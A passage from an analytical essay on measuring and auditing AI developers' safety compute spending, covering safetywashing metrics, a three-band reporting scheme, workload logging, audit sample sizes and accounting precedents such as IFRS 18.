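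Two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, gave very different results. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, closely followed capability, while a direct measure of calibration error did not. Consider one model that is 60 percent confident in every answer and right 60 percent of the time, and another that is 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. Their Brier scores, for which lower is better, are

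$$0.6(0.4)^2 + 0.4(0.6)^2 = 0.24$$

and

$$0.9(0.1)^2 + 0.1(0.9)^2 = 0.09.$$

The second model looks safer by this measure only because it answers more questions correctly. A developer that chose the Brier score could present ordinary capability gains as progress in calibration without reporting any false numbers.

The correlations cover models from 2024 and earlier, so they don't show how today's benchmarks behave. They also compare finished models, whereas an effect test for spending has to isolate the effect of one project. A safety project can be worthwhile even if its benchmark closely tracks capability, and it can still improve the product if the benchmark is independent of capability. *Safetywashing* does establish that a higher safety score alone doesn't show that safety work produced it. A better comparison would predict the score from the model's capability and credit safety work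 only with the remainder, much as McVay did with core earnings. As in her work, the remainder would depend on the statistical model used for the prediction.

A more recent proposal concerns the measure of capability itself. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). In its logarithmic form, for $N$ tokens and with $p_t$ the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, it is

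$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_t.$$

Lower values mean better predictions. OpenAI reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its recent models. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the right token rose from about 37 percent to more than 45 percent.

A developer could use perplexity in an effect test by training two small models with the same data and compute, using the new safety technique on only one. If that model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text better, the technique advances capability. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports an objection from Microsoft's AI chief that scores from different companies are not directly comparable. This matters less here because the same developer trains both models. Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score does not prove accuracy.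 Their objection is more serious for this test because customers pay for accurate answers.

Perplexity also fails to capture much of what happens after pretraining. OpenAI distinguishes pretraining from the later techniques that draw out a model's abilities, and Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-4o with o1 suggests how much those techniques can add. A post-training project could improve a model's results on hard problems without changing its pretraining perplexity. A developer that judged all its safety projects by perplexity would miss capability gains from post-training, where dual-purpose work is most common.

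### The cost of a strict definition

One objection to strict definitions is that they ignore safety work built into products. A developer that trains its main model to refuse dangerous requests may protect more people than one that publishes interpretability research nobody uses, but only the second developer's work counts as safety spending. The spending figure then measures how separate safety work is from product development, which is a poor guide to how much good the work does.

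A strict definition could also make the work less efficient. It counts none of the ledger's 20 units of training environments as safety, because they improve capability. The developer could instead spend 16 units on ordinary environments and 8 on a separate project to reduce cheating. It would then report 8 units of safety work, but it would have spent 4 more units in total and might have a worse model.

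Under a limit on capability work, the combined environments use 20 units of the allowance and the ordinary ones use 16, so the checks for cheating take up 4 units that could go to pretraining. A developer might drop the checks and rely on the separate project, or do without both.

Defenders of a strict rule can answer that it does not forbid dual-purpose work. Customers already pay for reliable models, so developers have a commercial reason to do much of this work even if it doesn't count as safety spending. This is a good answer for honesty and task success, which customers notice, but a weaker one for protections that mainly benefit other people, such as refusing to help with weapons, because a customer may never see their value.

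Strictness also matters when a government sets a required share. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan, asks how much a regulator loses by fixing the shares of compute before anyone knows how safety research works. Gan considers 13 possibilities. They differ, for example, in how productive safety research is, how well its results carry over to stronger models, and whether it also advances capability. For a rule $r$ and a possibility $\theta$, the regret is the extra probability of catastrophe compared with the best rule the regulator could have chosen with full knowledge:

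$$\text{regret}(r,\theta) = p(r,\theta) - \min_{r'} p(r',\theta).$$

The regulator picks the rule whose worst regret is smallest, within limits on how much service customers lose and how long development takes.

In the ten cases where safety research does not advance capability, the chosen rule is at most 0.28 percentage points worse than the informed choice. Where safety research does advance capability, the rule is up to 5.90 points worse in the main comparison, which assumes customers can immediately use the compute that finished research releases. If they can't use it, the rule is up to 4.86 points worse.

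In the model, the regret comes from requiring too little safety research, not from harm done by dual-purpose research. When safety research also advances capability, devoting compute to it delays development less and customers lose less, so the regulator could have required more of it. Knowing in advance whether safety research advances capability would eliminate the 5.90 points of regret, but knowing whether it was unproductive would not reduce them.

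This is a reason to identify dual-purpose work separately rather than hide it in either category. But even with low regret, the chosen rule leaves a 99 percent probability of catastrophe in the case where danger continues after development ends. Gan compares only rules with constant shares, chosen from a fixed grid, so a better rule might exist outside that grid. The model also assumes that the regulator sees the true shares, so none of these numbers include the loss that relabeled work would add.

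### Three bands instead of one figure

A developer could avoid forcing dual-purpose work into either category by reporting three bands: safety only, dual-purpose and other. The ledger would look like this:

| Band | Work | Units | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 20 units of alignment and interpretability, monitoring, danger tests, security | 90 | 9% |
| Dual-purpose | 10 units of alignment and interpretability that also make training more efficient, training environments, post-training | 180 | 18% |
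| Other | Coding tests, pretraining, capability experiments | 730 | 73% |

A strict reader can use 9 percent and a generous one 27 percent, and both can see where the difference comes from. A manager can put a borderline project in a category that describes it accurately, so it is harder to excuse claiming that the project is purely safety work. The report also includes the environments with checks for cheating, which reduces the incentive to split them into two less efficient projects.

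Developers can also abuse the middle band. If the developer adds a filter for dangerous text to its 500-unit training run and calls the whole run dual-purpose, the band grows from 18 to 68 percent. Requiring safety to make up a minimum share of a job's cost, such as a tenth, could keep the run out of the band. But developers would then design jobs to land just above the minimum.

The reasoning in *Union Carbide* offers a way to avoid the notch. The developer would report the dual-purpose total and, next to it, the part it would not have spent without the safety aim. In the ledger, that part might be all 10 units of the alignment and interpretability research, the 4 units that the checks for cheating added, and 15 units for rating answers to dangerous requests. The report would then show 180 units of dual-purpose work, including 29 spent only because of the safety aim. A filter that costs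 5 units would raise the second figure by 5, however large the training run around it.

These added costs are estimates of what a developer would have spent in a situation that never happened. Usually only the developer has the information to make these estimates, so it could exaggerate them. But an exaggeration would affect 29 units instead of 180, and a reader who distrusts the estimate can still use the 9 percent figure.

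Three bands are also harder to quote than one number. News outlets already disagreed about Anthropic's 12 percent, and a headline could easily report 27 percent as the safety share. A developer could reduce the confusion by always giving the safety-only figure first and by restating earlier periods, as the research credit requires, whenever it moves a kind of work from one band to another.

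## Records, disclosures and tests that make the label checkable

A developer that reports three bands still has to show that it put each job in the right one. If it sorts the jobs after the period has ended, its staff already know whether the safety share is falling short and have a reason to remember a borderline project as safety work. DXC and the shipbuilder in *Little Sandy Coal* both lacked records to support their labels. A developer can avoid this by recording each job's purpose when a team requests the chips, before anyone knows which label will make the reported figures look better. If someone changes the label later, the record should keep the original entry and show when, why and by whom it was changed.

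Dean and Larsen want companies to build and test a reporting system now, partly so that any later law is quicker to write. The early records would also give auditors a baseline. If a government later set a minimum safety share, an auditor could compare a developer's new labels with those it gave similar work before the labels affected compliance.

### Logging and sorting the work

Dean and Larsen's scheme begins with a database of every workload the company runs. They published the scheme quickly and say they are not very confident in any given detail. Each entry gives the GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time window and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the company also records the code and datasets, any jobs or AI agents it started, and the agent that launched it, if any. For inference, it records the model, the amount of text, and whether the output is later used in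 training. For monitoring, it records which workloads the monitor watches.

The links between entries are the most useful part for checking a safety label. If the output of a job labeled an honesty test became training data for the next model, the auditor can see that the job did more than test honesty. If a developer claims 30 units of monitoring, the auditor can look up what the monitors were watching.

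A log entry can still be ambiguous. One invented record in Dean and Larsen's diagram describes a research job that used 12,400 GPU-hours to run a program called "evals.py" on data called "rl-envs-v2". The program's name suggests an evaluation, but the data's name suggests practice tasks for reinforcement learning. The log also has no field for a job's purpose. Dean and Larsen's effect test doesn't need one, but a developer that uses a purpose test would have to add it.

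The company then sorts the entries into capability and other work, using AI for some of the sorting because people could not do it all. Soni reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and that the company screened more than a billion of their actions that month. Labeling each agent is not enough, because the same agent may write a safety test in the morning and training code in the afternoon. AI Futures Project similarly notes that limits on risk would require auditors to recognize the interactions in which AI is automating AI research.

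Idle chips leave no entries in the log, so the company has to estimate their share. A developer with 10,000 chips has 3.36 million chip-hours in two weeks. If its log accounts for 3.12 million, about 7 percent of the chip-hours were idle or spent on unlogged work. An auditor could check the estimate against the chips' electricity use, because a working chip draws far more power than an idle one.

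### Publishing and verifying the split

Along with the split, the company would publish its method, an estimated error rate, and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects outside capability research, drawn at random in proportion to the computing they used. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start by putting the report in the safety framework they publish under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. They want the report to move as soon as possible to somewhere misreporting has legal consequences, such as a company's financial disclosures.

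In the last step, an outside auditor verifies the report. Lifland considers the audit more necessary than publication, because a regulator that limits capability work could act on figures that only the auditor and the government have seen. A safety share, by contrast, is meant for customers, investors and the public, who can use it only if the company publishes it.

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have much more to gain by evading it. The auditor would then need additional measures.

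### What 30 projects can show

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the computing in the safety category is really other work. If the auditor draws $n$ projects in proportion to computing and recognizes every wrong label, the chance that the sample contains none is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

To find the largest error that a clean sample leaves plausible, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for $p$:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

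For 30 projects, $p$ is about 9.5 percent, so an auditor who finds no wrong labels can be 95 percent confident that less than that share of the sampled computing is mislabeled. Lowering the limit to 1 percent takes about 300 projects.

| Share of the category that is mislabeled | Chance that 30 projects reveal nothing | Chance that 300 projects reveal nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 5% |
| 5% | 21% | under 0.01% |
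| 10% | 4% | under 0.01% |
| 24% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |

The last row shows the rate that Chen and colleagues estimated for Chinese companies at the research thresholds. Even the smaller sample would almost certainly detect misclassification at that rate. The 9.5 percent also applies only to the category the auditor sampled. If the auditor sampled only the research with minimal effects on capability in Dean and Larsen's first disclosure and found no errors, at most 0.4 percentage points of the 4 percent would remain in doubt.

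Repeated reports make the evidence stronger. With one report every two weeks, ten clean samples cover 300 projects in 20 weeks, which limits the average error rate over that period to about 1 percent. An unusually bad two-week period could still go unnoticed.

An auditor can prevent a developer from hiding one large false project among many small genuine ones by sampling projects in proportion to the computing they used. Suppose a safety category of 90 units of computing contains 90 genuine projects of half a unit each and one relabeled training run of 45 units. If the auditor picks 30 of the 91 projects with equal chances, the auditor will miss the training run about two times out of three. If the auditor samples by computing, each draw has a 50% chance of selecting the training run, and the chance of missing it in all 30 draws is about one in a billion.

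The 9.5 percent limit assumes that the auditor recognizes every wrong label. If the auditor can recognize only half of the mislabeled work from the project descriptions, the limit becomes 19 percent. A developer will describe its projects favorably, so the auditor also needs the code and the budget request. The auditor should draw the sample after the developer has finalized its labels, or the developer could correct the labels on the sampled projects first.

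An auditor who finds errors in a sample can use them to correct the published figure. In the earlier example with random mistakes, the recorded safety share was 4.9 percent, and about 40 percent of the recorded safety work was something else. In a sample of 30 of those projects, the auditor would expect to find about 12 with the wrong label. With 12 errors, the 95 percent range for the mislabeled part runs from roughly 23 to 59 percent, so correctly recorded safety work would make up between 2.0 and 3.8 percent of the total. The auditor would need another sample to estimate the safety work recorded elsewhere.

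### An error the size of the safety share

Dean and Larsen argue that the additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to evade the audit. In their summary, they do not state what the 6 percent is a percentage of, so readers cannot tell how large an error it would allow in a safety share.

For a scheme meant to limit capability work, a possible error of 6 percent most naturally means 6 percent of all the company's compute. A company that reports 15 percent for capability research, the cap used in one estimate, might then really be using 21 percent. A government might accept that if the company had been using 66 percent before. But all the non-capability research in the first disclosure takes only 4 percent of compute, which is less than the possible error. Anthropic's safety work takes 6 percent of its research compute. If research used half of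 all its compute, which is only an assumption, safety work would take 3 percent of the total, and the error could be twice that amount.

If the 6 percent margin is instead a share of each category's own size, it hardly changes the figures. The 4 percent would lie between about 3.8 and 4.2 percent, and Anthropic's 6 percent between about 5.6 and 6.4 percent.

Even on the first reading, the error may not be in the safety figure, since the misreported work could be recorded as customer use or idle chips, or missing from the log. A safety share therefore needs its own error estimate, based on a sample of the work recorded as safety.

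### Patterns in the labels

The accounting tests also suggest where an auditor should look. Each pattern below could come from relabeling, but also has an innocent explanation.

| Pattern | Innocent explanation | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rises while a neighboring category falls by the same amount | The developer moved chips to new safety projects | Published splits show the movement, but only the logs show its cause |
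| Many labels change just before a report is due | Teams leave their paperwork until the deadline | A dated history of label changes, from inside the company |
| Reports cluster just above a promised share | The developer adjusts its real work to keep the promise | A year or more of published reports |
| The share falls back after a share sale or a vote on a law | A large safety project ended | Published reports, then project records |
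| The results of safety projects enter a product | The safety technique worked | Code and training records, from inside the company |

An auditor can usually explain the first pattern from the logs. If the developer moved chips, some capability jobs stop and jobs with different code and data start, whereas if it changed only the label, the same people keep running the same code.

For the third pattern, suppose a developer has promised a safety share of 10 percent, and that its share would normally vary evenly between 8 and 14 percent from one report to the next. About 2 of the 26 reports in a year should then fall between 10 and 10.5 percent. If 15 do, the developer is clearly managing the figure. As in the Chinese tax data, bunching alone does not show whether it does this through real safety work or by relabeling other work. Readers need many reports from the same developer for this test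 because there are too few developers to compare.

The fourth pattern is the counterpart of McVay's reversal test, and can reveal only relabeling for a single occasion.

The last pattern needs the most care, because good safety research ought to end up in products. The auditor has to ask what the product gained. A method that only makes the model refuse dangerous requests is still safety work after the developer adopts it. If the method mainly helps the model finish more paid tasks, the label was probably wrong, or the project belonged in the dual-purpose band. The auditor may find this out a year after the developer published the original share, so the reporting rules have to allow corrections.

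### Restating, reconciling and listing changes

If a developer must restate its earlier safety shares whenever it changes a definition, it may have to do so regularly, because large companies often change their categories. National Law Review's *How Companies Change Segment Disclosure* (2026) examined recent filings by about 600 companies worth at least $10 billion each, most of them for the third quarter of 2026. It found 29 changes at 21 companies in how they reported their segments, the parts of the business they show separately. In 13 cases a company added, removed or combined segments or moved activities between them, and in 8 it changed how it measured their performance. The manufacturer 3M moved costs from its business segments to its corporate unit, which makes the segments look more profitable without changing the company's total profit.

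The chipmaker Nvidia restated past figures when it changed how it assigns revenue to countries. It used to go by where it billed the customer, and now uses the location of the customer's headquarters. Under the new rule, China's share of revenue for the 2025 financial year rose from 13.1 to 19.2 percent, a difference of $7.9 billion, though the sales were the same. Without the restated figure, a reader comparing 2025 with 2026 would have seen growth in China that came partly from the new rule. National Law Review cites a former SEC lawyer's point that the restatement complicates the claim that Nvidia made the change to conceal its exposure to China.

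A developer should also reconcile its safety figure to a total that someone else has checked. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) describes Anthropic's share prospectus as the first largely audited look at the finances of a leading AI company. The prospectus gives expenses in dollars, so a developer in Anthropic's position would have to convert its GPU-hours to dollars to reconcile the two.

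Suppose the 1,000 units of research in the invented ledger cost 2,000 and serving customers costs 1,900, while the audited accounts show computing expenses of 4,000. The logs don't account for the other 100, which is only 2.5 percent of the expenses but more than half of the 180 spent on the ledger's 90 units of safety-only work. The developer might explain the gap with prepaid computing or a different exchange rate, but it might also have left a supplier's work out of the log.

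Outsiders could not yet carry out such a check on Anthropic. Strauss and O'Reilly object that it does not disclose how much it pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell it computing and distribute its models, and that it had not filed its contracts to buy computing from them. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), the table of contractual obligations stayed blank through five confidential amendments and the first public filing. The amendment of 2 November gave a total of $895.4 billion, which left out $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under arrangements without fixed dollar commitments. These are future obligations, so even the full contracts would show only how much computing Anthropic can buy, and an auditor would still need its bills to learn how much it used.

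The simplest protection is a list of projects that changed category. Accountants often explain the change in a balance with a roll-forward, a table that leads from the opening figure to the closing one. For the developer that renamed 50 units of capability work, it might look like this:

| Change in safety work | Units |
|---|---|
| Start of the period | 30 |
| New projects | +5 |
| Finished projects | −3 |
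| Projects relabeled as safety | +50 |
| Projects relabeled as something else | −2 |
| End of the period | 80 |

The table lets readers see that new work added only 5 units and ask about the 50. A developer could evade the list by closing a project and opening an identical one under another name, so the auditor should check new projects for code from closed ones.

### IFRS 18 as a model

International accounting rules will soon require something similar for adjusted profits. IFRS 18, which the International Accounting Standards Board issued in April 2024, applies to financial years that begin on or after 1 January 2027, though companies may adopt it earlier. It covers management-defined performance measures, subtotals of income and expenses that the standards do not specify but that a company uses in public to convey its managers' view of performance. DXC's adjusted net income was a figure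 of this kind, although DXC reports under American rules.

A company must put all such measures in a single note to its accounts. It must explain how it calculates each measure and why the measure is useful, and reconcile the measure to the closest subtotal that the standards define. If it changes a calculation, it must give the reason and normally restate the earlier year. The note is part of the financial statements, so, unlike DXC's adjusted earnings, it is covered by the auditor's opinion.

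IFRS 18 does not define an unusual cost. The board proposed a definition in 2019 and later dropped it, so a company can still choose which costs to exclude, as long as it shows them. Most companies will first apply the standard in their reports for 2027, so it is too early to know whether it will lead them to shift fewer costs.

IFRS 18 would not apply to safety spending even at a developer that used international rules, because neither a total made up only of expenses nor a share of GPU-hours counts as a performance measure under the standard. A law or voluntary code would have to borrow its requirements to cover them. For financial years that begin after 15 December 2026, American rules will require listed companies to break down their main expense lines in the notes, showing amounts such as staff pay and depreciation. This will show how much of a developer's research expense is pay. But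 it may not isolate computing costs, because depreciation covers the chips a developer owns, while the rent it pays a cloud company has no required line of its own.

There is some evidence that finer breakdowns help, since companies appear to do less classification shifting when their income statements have more lines or are easier to compare with others in their industry. The association is weaker where the audit is complex. For AI developers, this favors a shared set of categories, which would let readers ask why one company's evaluations take five times as much computing as another's. But reporting a figure prominently also gives managers more reason to inflate it, as the separate line for research did in China, so a finer breakdown works best alongside a list of reclassified projects.

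### Secrets, costs and disputed cases

If a developer published full records, a competitor could read 30 project descriptions every two weeks and learn which methods the developer thinks are promising. The developer could give the auditor the full descriptions and publish vaguer ones, but readers would then have to rely on the auditor's judgment. To protect their privacy, some customers have agreements under which the developer does not keep their prompts or the model's answers, so Dean and Larsen's log would have no transcripts for them. Without them, an auditor would struggle to tell whether such a customer was an ordinary business or a supplier producing training data for the developer.

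The cost of logging depends on how much the developer already records. Anthropic screens every action its agents take, so it presumably has some of the necessary systems. Small jobs can be logged in less detail because they rarely appear in a sample weighted by computing use, but the developer must not be able to avoid detailed logging by splitting a large job into small ones. Human review would probably cost more than logging. If an auditor needs half a day for each project, 30 projects take 15 working days and 300 take 150. A report every two weeks would then require one or two full-time reviewers for 30 projects and 15 reviewers for 300.

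Experts can disagree about a label even when the records are complete. Westover and Sheffield say the boundaries are too fuzzy to measure perfectly whether an activity will end up improving capability. Anthropic's planned outside evaluators would come from several organizations, so two of them could label the same jobs independently, which would directly test how much this fuzziness affects the labels.

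Suppose two evaluators each label 10 of 100 equally large jobs as safety. They choose 5 of the same jobs, and each chooses 5 that the other rejects. They agree on 90 of the 100 jobs, but two people who each picked 10 at random would agree on about 82. Both evaluators would report a safety share of 10 percent, though they agree on only 5 of the 15 jobs that either counted.
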